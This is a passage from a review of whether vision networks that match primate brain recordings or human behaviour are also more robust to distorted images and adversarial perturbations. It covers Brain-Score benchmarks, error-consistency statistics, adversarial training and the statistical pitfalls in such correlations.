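The correlation was 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The ordinary network's changes tended to affect local texture such as hair and fur, while the adversarially trained network's changes strengthened the contours of faces. When the team made images on which the two models disagreed, only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses.

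Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes an extension of the small study of ten sites and two networks to ten networks and five macaques, with recordings from V3, V4 and the front part of IT. Apart from AlexNet, most of the networks predicted responses to natural images about equally well. The images they generated differed greatly, and those from adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers controlled the neurons most consistently. In hearing research, Skrill (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness*, similarly reports that standard and adversarially trained networks make almost identical predictions of fMRI responses to natural sounds.

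A network that does poorly on this test may still have the right features. Wang and colleagues note that some networks whose images failed to drive neurons could still predict which images from other networks would drive them. Such networks may fail because they push an image in unusual directions that photographs never constrained.

A related approach leaves the brain out of the final step. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, fitted encoding models to human fMRI responses in areas selective for faces, bodies and places. They then searched for image changes too small for people to notice that would shift a model's predicted response as much as possible. The sensitivity of a model is

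s = max |g(f(x)) − g(f(x + δ))|, over all changes δ no larger than ε

where f is the network, g the fitted map and x the image. The 14 standard networks predicted the brain about equally well, but tiny changes could push their predictions far off, and changes tailored to one network often had little effect on another. Adversarially trained networks were much steadier. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* gives figures for a similar comparison: the normalised variance between models was 0.002 for prediction accuracy and 0.025 for sensitivity. In that comparison, adversarial training also lowered accuracy in predicting brain responses.

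McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone looking at the altered images. They assume that a change too small to see hardly alters the brain's response. This is reasonable, but it has not been measured for noise aimed at particular brain areas.

These tests all separate networks mostly by whether they had adversarial training. The results are weak evidence about robustness to natural shift and could even mislead, because adversarial training can lower accuracy on corrupted images. It did so for the ResNet50 of Dapello and colleagues, especially on fog. A brain score based on synthesised images might therefore rank networks well by resistance to attacks but poorly by accuracy in fog. No published study seems to have correlated neural control with accuracy on corrupted or restyled images.

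The same concern applies to the poster. If the 70 networks include many adversarially trained ones, and if synthetic images favour them as the control experiments suggest, their low clean accuracy could raise their effective robustness and produce the V4 and IT correlation even if they are no more accurate on shifted images. Choksi and colleagues' abstract does not list the networks, so this is a guess.

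### Why early and late areas might differ

The regional pattern may arise because the areas respond to different features. V1 and V2 respond to local edges, contrast and fine patterns, which change when texture changes. IT responds to whole objects, which remain the same in a photograph and a painting. A network that processes local patterns as V1 and V2 do might therefore cope better when textures change, while IT scores on photographs might be too similar across competent networks to predict robustness.

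In NSD-synthetic, spiral gratings drove V1 more strongly than the other early areas, and V1 responded most to certain spatial frequencies. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) describes a measure of how consistently different people's brains represent each image. An image's score in early areas was only weakly related to its score in higher areas, so the two stages respond to different image properties. There is also good evidence that different networks get similar fitted scores in higher areas. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found that nine quite different designs all explained human IT well after training and fitting. Prince and colleagues cite surveys in which hundreds of networks were within 0.1 of each other in their correlation with responses in high-level visual cortex.

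Linking these findings to robustness is conjecture. Nobody seems to have shown, across a large pool of networks, that a better match to V1 or V2 makes a network rely less on texture. The V2-like network in *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* fits the idea, since it did better on distorted images than a fully supervised network of the same design, despite much lower ImageNet accuracy. But it is only one network, and its learning method also differed from the supervised network's.

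The bunching of IT scores probably doesn't explain the poster's natural-image result. Evidence for the bunching comes largely from methods that fit a map or reweight features, which pull networks' scores together. Choksi and colleagues used RSA, and if they did so without reweighting, their scores probably varied more. Shen and colleagues also used a measure without a fitted map, and their scores varied enough to track accuracy, but the link mostly disappeared after a rough adjustment for clean accuracy. Effective robustness also adjusts for clean accuracy, so using it may have removed the signal in the 70-network study in the same way.

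Synthetic images might restore a signal in higher areas because networks match those areas less well on such images, which leaves more room for networks to differ. According to *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found in 2021 that networks match human visual cortex less well than commonly assumed, especially for higher-order representations of artificial stimuli.

But the NSD-synthetic data suggest that the V4 and IT correlation may only repeat the V1 and V2 result and have nothing to do with IT's role in recognising objects. The gratings and noise in the dataset contain few objects, so they give higher areas little to respond to. Gifford and colleagues found reliable signal mainly in V1 to V4, and they caution that conclusions from the dataset are likely to be most robust for lower areas. They also found that different areas represented the images in very similar ways,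 even when they compared one person's V1 with another person's higher areas, which rules out shared scanner noise as the cause. If the poster used these recordings or similar ones, "similarity to IT" on synthetic images may largely reflect V1-like responses in IT.

Choksi and colleagues could check this with their existing data by correlating robustness with IT similarity on synthetic images while controlling for V1 similarity. If the correlation remains, IT responses to unusual images contain information about robustness that V1 responses lack. Recording IT responses to synthetic images that do show objects, such as silhouettes, cartoons and line drawings, would be a better test, because the recordings and the robustness benchmark would then both use images of recognisable objects.

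## Do behavioural scores track robustness better than neural scores?

Behavioural scores rise with accuracy on distorted images, but the link is no stronger than the best one for neural scores, and much of it comes from how the behavioural scores work. Across the 52 networks in the best-documented comparison, the correlation between behavioural scores and accuracy on distorted images is about 0.53, against 0.46 between IT predictivity and accuracy on new image styles. The most widely used behavioural score counts the errors a network shares with people, so it depends on how many errors each makes, and it counts them on distorted images. A study of people's judgements of how similar pictures are avoids both problems and gives better evidence that human-like networks are more robust.

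### The image-by-image score

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, collected over a million trials in which people and macaques briefly saw a picture and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The experiment used 2,400 images and 276 pairs of objects. For each image, the team calculated d′, which measures how reliably viewers tell the right object from an alternative, allowing for how often they choose that object by mistake. They then subtracted the average d′ for the same pair of objects to find which images were harder or easier than others of their kind. A network's score is the correlation between the resulting pattern for the network and the one for primates, corrected for noise.

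The networks of the time confused the same kinds of objects as primates did, but none matched the primate pattern across individual images. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports correlations that suggest what a good match looks like. On one set of images, human patterns correlated at 0.77 with those of macaques and at 0.73 with those of marmosets. Human patterns from two different experimental settings correlated at 0.90.

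Because of the subtraction, being uniformly better does not raise a network's score, so this score depends less on accuracy than a simple count of agreements would. The images show rendered objects on natural backgrounds, without added noise or blur. However, the population evidence on robustness mostly concerns a different score, error consistency.

### Error consistency and its ceiling

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, point out that earlier image-by-image comparisons pooled the answers of many participants before comparing them with a network's. Their measure compares two individual observers, who can be people or networks, and records only whether each got each image right. It is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters:

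κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both observers got right or both got wrong. Expected agreement is the share on which two independent observers with accuracies p and q would agree by chance, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A κ of 0 means that the observers agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

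The subtraction removes chance agreement, but accuracy still limits the score. Suppose a person gets 90% of the images right and a network gets 60%. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Even if the network misses every image the person misses, the person is right and the network wrong on 30% of all images. Observed agreement therefore cannot exceed 0.70, and κ cannot exceed (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29.

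The ceiling depends on the two accuracies, not just the gap between them. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* derives an upper limit of (1 − d)² / (1 + d²) for any two observers whose accuracies differ by d. For a gap of 0.3, the limit is 0.45, which only a pair with accuracies of 65% and 35% can reach.

This matters for one of the best-known results about error consistency. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, counting the shape as the correct answer. People's κ with each other was 0.331, but a ResNet-50's κ with people was only 0.068. The team concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. People were right on about 78% of these images and the ResNet-50 on 18%. With accuracies that far apart, the network's κ could not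 have been much above 0.12, so the observed 0.068 is more than half of the maximum. The accuracy gap is itself a large difference between people and the network, but the low κ is little evidence of any further difference.

The same experiment included CORnet-S, which then had the best overall Brain-Score. Its error consistency (κ) with people was 0.066, no higher than the ResNet-50's, while the two networks' κ with each other was 0.711. Across the ordinary networks in the study, error consistency with people was at most weakly related to any of six Brain-Score measures.

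In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ as the share of answers that one observer would have to copy from another, equally accurate observer, while answering the rest independently. If the observers' accuracies differ, κ is that share multiplied by a factor for the mismatch. This factor equals 1 when people are right on half of the images, so Klein and colleagues recommend making the images hard enough to reach that accuracy.

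κ also depends on how researchers obtain a network's answer. Since people chose among 16 everyday categories, Geirhos and colleagues averaged a network's probabilities over the ImageNet classes in each category. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that this averaging makes networks favour some categories, and that their shared bias inflates their agreement with each other. Geirhos and colleagues rejected the alternative of training a new classifier for the 16 categories because the choices made in training could distort the comparison.

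### Accuracy and error consistency in 52 networks

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of whether robust networks make human-like errors. Ninety people classified distorted images in 85,120 trials, and 52 networks classified the same images. The 17 datasets included noise, blur, lowered contrast, rotation, sketches and silhouettes. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, so their accuracy might have been higher with more time.

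The best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the datasets, but none matched people's error consistency with each other. Across all the networks in the published tables, accuracy and error consistency have a correlation of 0.53, with a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.70 if the networks count as independent. The 0.46 reported for IT predictivity and new image styles is well within that interval, so this result gives no evidence that behavioural scores do better than the best neural result.

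Without one network, Noisy Student, this correlation rises to about 0.64. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, had the highest accuracy on distorted images (82.9%) but a κ of only 0.169, close to the 0.165 of AlexNet, which was 43.4% accurate. Its κ was probably low because it was much more accurate than people, and a large gap in accuracy limits how high κ can be.

This may also explain why the study's results differed between datasets. On five datasets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and images with conflicting shape and texture), people were more accurate than the networks, and a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly. On the other 12, networks exceeded human accuracy, and more robust networks were no more consistent with people than less robust ones. If people get 70% of images right, the highest possible κ is 0.60 for a network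 at 50%, 1 at 70% and 0.41 at 90%. As networks improve, this maximum rises until they reach human accuracy and then falls. The formula for κ would therefore produce roughly these results even if networks' strategies had not become any more human-like.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain error consistency, though. CLIP and ViT-L, an image transformer, had nearly the same average accuracy on distorted images (70.8% and 70.6%) but κ values of 0.281 and 0.222, although their accuracies may have differed on individual datasets. In a regression over the 52 networks, training on more than the standard ImageNet set was associated with both higher accuracy and higher error consistency, so it could produce a correlation between them without either one causing the other.

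Five ResNet-50s that differ only in the strength of their adversarial training give a cleaner comparison:

| Size of training attacks | Accuracy on distorted images (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5 | 0.178 |
| 0.5 | 55.1 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 54.7 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 53.0 | 0.239 |
| 5 | 50.1 | 0.240 |

Stronger adversarial training made the five networks' errors more human-like, but beyond the mildest attacks it lowered their accuracy on distorted images. The network with the most human-like errors was the least accurate on images with noise, blur and the other distortions. V1 scores similarly rose with resistance to attacks but not with accuracy on corrupted images.

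### Later analyses of the same data

Klein and colleagues re-analysed the 2021 results by resampling the trials. The gap between people and networks held up, but many differences between networks did not. With 400 trials, the 95% interval around a single κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks. Even after averaging over many datasets, every network's interval overlapped its neighbours'. When they ranked the networks again on each resample, the average Kendall's τ with the original order was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. Noise of this size would somewhat weaken a correlation over all 52 networks, but it matters much more when choosing between two good ones. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, the leader is a CLIP transformer, and any of the other nine networks in the top ten could have been second best.

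Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, looked at a different weakness, which is that averaging over levels of distortion mixes easy images with nearly unrecognisable ones. They measured the difficulty of each of 65 conditions by how far it lowered human accuracy, in units of the spread between people on undistorted images:

Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

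The conditions fell into four groups, from about as easy as undistorted images to so hard that people were guessing. Human errors depended more on the level of difficulty than on the kind of distortion. For example, errors on strongly blurred images can resemble errors on very noisy images more than errors on slightly blurred ones.

Networks trained on images with captions had the most consistently human-like errors under both moderate and severe distortion, but no network agreed with people as much as people agree with each other. Convolutional networks and vision transformers swapped ranks as the distortions became more severe. The benchmark's mix of mild and severe conditions therefore affects any ranking by average error consistency, and any correlation between that ranking and robustness.

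### The circularity problem

Brain-Score's behavioural average already reflects how networks handle distorted images, so correlating it with accuracy on such images is partly circular. The noise, blur and contrast images in the 2021 data resemble several corruptions in ImageNet-C, and the sketches come from ImageNet-Sketch. A network that fails on nearly all sketches will have low accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and, because of the ceiling, a low κ with people who recognise the sketches easily.

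The defence is that human-like behaviour can't be measured without distorted images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people and networks were both about 96% accurate in the 2020 experiments, which leaves few errors to compare. If only one observer makes errors, κ is zero, and if neither does, κ is undefined. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that unnatural stimuli reveal how a system works, as bars of light did when neuroscientists first studied V1. On this view, a human-like network should make the same errors as people on distorted images.

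This is a good reason to use the images to test human-likeness, but it doesn't mean the correlation is evidence that human-like networks are more robust. To show that, a study would need to measure error consistency on one set of images and accuracy on another, for example by using error consistency on noisy images to predict accuracy on sketches. It would also need to control for accuracy on the images used to measure consistency, just as studies of neural scores need to control for clean accuracy.

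The few results for undistorted images do not support such a link. Among the 16 networks in the 2020 study, those with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower error consistency with people on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and accuracy explained 21% of the variance. The relation was positive for silhouettes (25%) and absent for line drawings and for images with conflicting shapes and textures. The photograph result is weak evidence either way because it comes from only two human observers and very few errors.

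### Human similarity judgements

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* largely avoids the circularity, because its human data are judgements of how similar two pictures are and don't include errors on distorted images. It uses more than 425,000 judgements by 1,200 people over six sets of images. As in basic RSA, the study compared the similarities between images in each of 491 networks with people's judgements, without fitting anything to the human data. It measured the match with two kinds of correlation and with triplets, counting how often the network and people agreed on whether one picture is more like a second or a third.

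Networks that agreed more with people were more accurate on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, even in a partial correlation that controlled for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. This is the most direct support for a link between human-likeness and natural robustness, and the IT study lacked this control. With 491 networks, though, even a correlation of about 0.09 would be statistically significant, so a significant correlation could still be too weak to help anyone choose a network.

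Differences in training data might also explain part of the result. The study describes its 491 networks as pre-trained on the standard ImageNet set, which would largely rule this out, but the public library that supplied them also contains networks, such as Noisy Student, that first learned from much larger collections. If the 491 include some of these, controlling for ImageNet accuracy is not enough to rule out an effect of training data.

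The study's theory models learning as a teacher describing a new object to a student only by answering questions such as "is it more like the first object or the second?" If the two disagree on a fraction ε of such questions, each answer carries 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits. That is one bit when they always agree, about half a bit at 10% disagreement, and zero at 50%. The value rises again beyond 50%, because a student who knows that the answers are usually reversed can flip them. The theory therefore predicts that networks with very high or very low alignment will learn from few examples better than those in between, and the experiments showed this pattern.

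The argument is looser for robustness because it treats recognising objects in a new style as learning from no examples, a reading the study acknowledges is less intuitive. A U-shaped relation would also make the sign of a correlation depend on which networks are included.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Unlike that study, many comparisons with behaviour first adjust a network's features to fit the human data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this procedure can identify the right model when the right answer is known. They worked with 4.5 million human judgements, in each of which a person saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. The test went as follows:

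1. They fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 networks' features to the human choices, and adjusted the randomness of its answers to match how often people disagree.
2. They used one fitted network to generate artificial choices, as if it were the human participants.
3. They fitted all 20 original networks to these choices from scratch and checked which one best predicted choices about new images.
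4. They repeated this with every network as the source and 30 random samples of pictures, which gave 600 simulations for each amount of data.

The network that generated the choices ranked first less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated choices. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the procedure is very informative, but more data did not remove the remaining errors. Avitan and Golan attribute these errors mainly to the fitting step, which changes which images a network treats as similar and so makes networks harder to tell apart.

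The errors were also systematic, since some networks won too often on data that others had generated. This is worse for a study of robustness than random noise, which would only weaken a correlation. If the networks that win too often are also robust, perhaps because they are large or trained on more varied images, the fitting procedure could create a correlation between behavioural scores and robustness. It could also hide a real correlation if those networks are fragile.

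Error consistency and the similarity comparison over 491 networks avoid this particular problem because neither fits a network's features to human choices. Neural predictivity does use a fitted map, and its recordings are also noisy, so the same kind of misidentification is a plausible risk for neural scores. Avitan and Golan did not simulate brain data, however, so their 80% figure does not apply directly to neural scores.

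## How do the choice of benchmarks and the choice of models change the result?

The choice of benchmarks or models can change the size of a correlation between brain scores and robustness, and the choice of benchmarks can also reverse its sign. The best evidence comes from the final version of the study by Hoak and colleagues, who compared 144 networks' scores on 105 Brain-Score benchmarks with their accuracy under adversarial attack. Average scores predicted that accuracy poorly. Correlations for individual benchmarks ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive, and every category of benchmark included both.

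The study applies to natural shift only by analogy, since a network can resist adversarial attacks well and still do badly on foggy images. But anyone who correlates Brain-Score results with accuracy on shifted images must choose among the same benchmarks and largely the same networks.

### 144 networks and 105 benchmarks

Brain-Score had results for 434 networks, 240 of them in its public registry. From those 240, Hoak and colleagues removed 89 that did not suit ImageNet or that the attack software could not handle, and then the seven with a simulated V1 stage. Most of the remaining 144 are convolutional networks such as ResNets. The rest include transformers, and some of the 144 were adversarially trained.

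There are 37 neural, 43 behavioural and 25 engineering benchmarks. Only ten of the neural benchmarks measure neural predictivity with a fitted map. Another 22 compare the tuning of a network's units, such as their preferred orientation or spatial frequency, with that of V1 neurons, and five use RSA. A plain average over the 37 would therefore mostly measure V1 tuning, whereas Brain-Score's own average weights V1, V2, V4 and IT equally. The paper does not make clear which of these averages it uses.

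The robustness test was AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. All but one use the network's gradients, which indicate how changing each pixel would affect its error. Hoak and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. They kept the attacks weak so that the networks would still differ in accuracy. The smallest limit matches the 2020 V1 study, and the largest is a quarter of the usual limit in ImageNet robustness rankings.

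The table gives the share of the variance in accuracy under attack that each average score explained.

| Average score | 0.25 steps | 0.5 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Five of these nine relations were significant at the 5% level. If we divide the threshold by nine to allow for the number of tests, only the neural average at the weakest attack and the engineering average at the two weaker attacks remain significant. The published p-values fit samples of about 115 to 120 networks better than 144, so some networks probably lacked an average score. With all 144, the 2.9% for neural scores at the strongest attack would have been just significant, at about p = 0.04 instead of the reported 0.07.

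Clean accuracy may account for part of the relation at the weakest attack, and Hoak and colleagues did not control for it. A network that misclassifies most clean images will also misclassify most attacked ones, and the pool seems to contain such networks. The list published with an earlier version of the study includes nine networks whose names suggest that they were trained on only 1, 10 or 100 images per category. Networks trained on so little data also tend to have low brain scores, which would produce a positive correlation without any link to robustness.

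The engineering benchmarks include ObjectNet and the noise, blur, weather and digital groups of ImageNet-C. These data could be used to test directly whether each neural score tracks accuracy on corrupted images, but the study correlates the scores only with accuracy under attack.

### Which benchmarks went with robustness

Hoak and colleagues computed Spearman's correlation between scores on each benchmark and accuracy at each attack strength. Among the neural benchmarks, those for V4 and IT had the strongest positive correlations under the two weaker attacks. Under the strongest attack, the neural benchmark with the highest correlation was predictivity for V2 responses to synthesised textures. Benchmarks based on human fMRI tended to have the most negative correlations.

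Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with accuracy under the two stronger attacks, which seems to conflict with the finding that adversarial training made the errors of five ResNet-50s more human-like. The mix of networks may explain this. The pool contains many large transformers trained on captioned internet images, and such training is associated with human-like errors but offers little protection against attack. A relation that is positive within one architecture can therefore be negative across the whole pool.

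At the strongest attack, the engineering benchmarks that correlated most with robustness measured whether a network classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. Hoak and colleagues conclude that robust networks rely more on shape and process texture more like people do. They call some benchmarks strong predictors of robustness, but the colour scale of their chart runs only from −0.4 to 0.4. If the best correlations are around 0.4, a single benchmark accounts for about 16% of the variation in the networks' ranks.

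The earlier version used 118 networks, 106 benchmarks and Pearson's correlation for the individual benchmarks. Its averages explained more variance than the later version's, up to 13% for neural scores, 7.1% for behavioural scores and 27% for engineering scores. The switch to Spearman's correlation cannot explain the drop, because both versions used linear fits for the averages. The most likely cause is the added networks. The drop is also small enough to be due to chance. With 118 independent networks, the 95% interval for the neural correlation of 0.36 (13% of variance) would be about 0.19 to 0.51.

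The two versions also describe the individual benchmarks differently. In the earlier version, correlations for the neural benchmarks were stable and mostly positive as the attacks grew stronger, while those for the engineering benchmarks were extreme in both directions. The final version reverses these descriptions. It is also inconsistent about the engineering benchmarks, describing their correlations as more stable under stronger attacks but then saying that most of them weaken. Because the networks and the type of correlation both changed between versions, it is impossible to tell which change caused the difference, or whether one of the descriptions is a mistake.

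Predictivity for V2 textures and the shape benchmarks stood out in both versions. The V1 texture benchmark, which uses the same kind of images as the 2020 V1 study, stood out only in the earlier version. This is some evidence that the V2 and shape results are stable, though the second pool probably contains most of the first.

### 315 correlations

Testing 105 benchmarks at three attack strengths produces 315 correlations. If no benchmark were related to robustness, about 16 correlations would still be significant at the 5% level, roughly half of them positive and half negative. Chance would therefore produce some of the clearly positive and clearly negative cells in a chart of these results.

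The largest correlations are the most likely to be exaggerated. If 105 independent benchmarks had no real relation to robustness, the strongest correlation across 144 networks would still typically be about 0.23 in absolute value. Tested alone, that correlation would look highly significant, because the usual threshold for 144 networks is 0.16.

The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple testing by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 315 tests it requires p < 0.00016, which means a correlation of about 0.31 or more across 144 networks. Correlations near 0.4 would still be significant, but those between 0.16 and 0.31 would not. The correction is too strict here because the 315 tests overlap heavily. The three attack strengths rank the networks similarly, and 17 of the behavioural benchmarks measure error consistency on data from a single project.

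Hoak and colleagues do not mention a correction for the individual benchmarks. A better check would be to pick the most promising benchmarks using half of the networks, keeping related networks in the same half, and then measure those benchmarks' correlations on the other half. The selection would not inflate the second set of correlations.

### The networks with a simulated V1

Hoak and colleagues attribute AutoAttack's failure on the seven networks with a simulated V1 stage to altered or masked gradients. When gradients are masked, an attack that follows them fails even though damaging changes to the image exist. Hoak and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated these networks' robustness for this reason.

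The suspicion is reasonable, since the simulated V1 adds random noise to its responses, which makes gradients unreliable. But Dapello and colleagues had already reduced this noise by averaging ten gradient estimates at every step of the attack. They also showed that accuracy fell to 0% as the attacks grew and that attacks with more steps did more damage, which suggests that the gradients were informative. When they switched the noise off during the attack and the test, the network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. In reply to reviewers, they also reported a search over step sizes and up to 128 gradient estimates per step, which lowered accuracy only from 29.1% to 26.0% at the strongest limit Hoak and colleagues later used, while an ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.8%.

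AutoAttack may also not be the right test for a network with random responses. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports that it can evaluate such networks if it averages 20 gradient computations. However, *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that it did much worse than attacks designed for randomness. One reason is that its attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may be a fluke when responses are random.

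An independent test partly supports both sides. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) put the simulated V1 in front of a small network and trained it on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with pixel changes of up to 8/255, the usual limit for that dataset and 32 times the weakest limit in the other two studies. Under a 20-step gradient attack, the network got 9.5% right, about chance for ten categories, while an adversarially trained network got 31.5%. AutoAttack was a weaker test of the V1 network, leaving it at 27.6%. Su and Kempe call the network's robustness genuine but slight.

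These hybrids therefore seem robust to very small changes but lose most of that robustness at standard attack strengths. Hoak and colleagues used very small changes, so the seven networks would probably have combined good V1 scores with high accuracy under attack. Leaving them out probably lowered the correlation for V1 benchmarks somewhat, although seven versions of one idea provide much less evidence than seven independent networks.

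### How the overall Brain-Score hides the neural scores

The choice of benchmark matters a lot because the benchmarks agree poorly with one another. Ahlert and colleagues compared 69 alignment metrics on the 80 networks that had scores for all of them. The average rank correlation between two metrics was only 0.198, and some correlations were negative. Behavioural metrics agreed well with each other, especially those computed from the same data. Metrics for V4 and IT also agreed more with others for the same area than with the rest. Two metrics from outside Brain-Score did not fit this pattern. The one based on people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures correlated more with V1 metrics than with other behavioural metrics, and the one comparing the image regions that people and networks rely on did not correlate significantly with any other metric.

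The overall Brain-Score is the mean of a network's neural and behavioural averages, but the behavioural average explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score and the neural average 33.33%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two averages are correlated.) The average that varies more between networks has more influence on the ranking. If the overall score is exactly the mean of the two, these figures imply that behavioural scores varied almost four times as widely as neural ones. The two networks with the highest overall scores ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores.

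A correlation between robustness and the overall Brain-Score therefore mostly reflects behavioural scores, some of them measured on distorted images. Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the scores. The first rescales every metric to the same mean and spread before averaging, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original. Behaviour still dominated, because a few networks have extreme neural scores. The second averages each network's ranks across all metrics, and its ranking correlated at only 0.47 with the original.

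Ahlert and colleagues do not consider the changes in ranking dramatic, but they warn that these could greatly affect correlations with other quantities. The correlation limits used earlier for ImageNet-V2 show how large the effect could be. If the original ranking correlated with robustness at 0.50, the rescaled average could correlate with robustness at anything from 0.12 to 0.80, and the average of ranks at anything from −0.53 to almost 1. The real values would probably be less extreme, but the averaging method could easily determine whether a study reports a link.

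Missing scores add to the problem. Only 88 of the 241 networks then on Brain-Score had results for every metric that counts towards the overall score. Most fell into groups with 50, 33, 30 or 5 non-zero scores, presumably because their owners did not rerun them when the platform added benchmarks. A network's average can therefore depend on its submission date.

### Related networks are not independent points

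Near-copies of one design add little independent evidence, and they can make up much of a pool of models. Ahlert and colleagues could score 42 networks on every measure, including the two from outside Brain-Score, and 25 of them came from three families: 13 versions of MobileNetV2, six versions of BiT-S and six EfficientNets trained with the same method. Similarly, 26 of the 47 networks in *Only Brains Align with Brains* share one design and one set of training images and differ in the task they learned.

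A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If networks come in families of m, the effective number of independent networks is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ_B · ρ_R)

where ρ_B and ρ_R measure how alike members of a family are in brain score and in robustness, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). Take 144 networks in families of six, with both values at an invented 0.7. The effective number is 144 / 3.45, or about 42, and the correlation needed for significance rises from 0.16 to 0.30. The neural average at the weakest attack, with a correlation of about 0.31, would then be only just significant.

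Researchers can account for this by averaging each family into one point or by resampling whole families instead of individual networks. Either method would widen the reported intervals.

### A few robust networks can create a slope

Adversarially trained networks are far more accurate under attack than all others, so a few of them can determine a correlation. Suppose brain score and robustness are uncorrelated across 27 ordinary networks. Adding three adversarially trained networks that are three standard deviations above the average of the 27 on both measures raises the correlation to 0.47, which is significant for 30 networks. That correlation reflects the difference between the two kinds of training and would not help predict which of the 27 is more robust.

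The 2020 V1 correlation included three adversarially trained networks. It fell from 0.85 to 0.73 without them, so it did not depend on them entirely. Hoak and colleagues do not report their results without adversarially trained networks, but they plotted all 144 networks so that those with similar benchmark scores lie close together. The robust networks formed one tight cluster, while the others were scattered. Hoak and colleagues take this as a sign that specific kinds of alignment lead to robustness. An equally good explanation is that the robust networks share a training method that affects both their robustness and their benchmark scores. Six names on the earlier list of 118 contain the word "robust", and four of those belong to ResNet50s.

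A real difference between the groups may not hold within them. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied only robust networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of four robust networks confidently disagreed, for example about whether an image showed a lion or a race car, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. They then tested other networks from a public ranking of robust models, excluding seven related to the original four.

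The remaining 17 networks agreed with people on 67.3% of choices on average, while people agreed with each other on 81.3%. Six correlations between the networks' size or accuracy and their agreement with people ranged from −0.312 to 0.147, and none was significant. With 17 networks, a correlation had to be above about 0.48 in absolute value to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relation. Still, it found no evidence that larger or more accurate robust networks categorise images more as people do.

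### When scores barely differ

Narrow ranges of brain scores weaken correlations for two reasons. The first is measurement error. Every brain score depends on which neurons the experimenters recorded and which images they showed, so it differs somewhat from the score that unlimited data would give. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much such errors shrink a correlation:

r_observed = r_true · √(reliability of brain score × reliability of robustness)

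The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance across networks that reflects real differences and not error. If real brain scores have a standard deviation of s and the errors one of e, the reliability is s² / (s² + e²). The same error therefore does more harm when the networks are more alike. Suppose the true correlation is 0.50, the error is 0.02 and robustness has a reliability of 0.98:

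| Spread of true brain scores | Reliability of brain score | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The table's figures are optimistic, because a narrower range of brain scores usually lowers the true correlation as well. Brain score then explains less of the variation in robustness, while other causes vary as much as before. If the true correlation is 0.50 in the pool, where brain scores have a spread of 0.10, and the relation is linear, it falls to about 0.11 among networks with a spread of 0.02. Measurement error reduces it further, to 0.08. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in Spearman's formula corrects for measurement error but not for the narrower range.

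Error in the scores matters less when the pool of networks is broad. Across 594 vision networks, Shen and colleagues found that the networks' scores for one person correlated at 0.970 to 0.999 with their scores for another, so differences between people can hardly have weakened the correlations with accuracy. Error matters more among good, similar networks, where someone choosing a model most needs help. In the *Small-scale adversarial perturbations* comparison, for example, brain prediction accuracy hardly varied between models.

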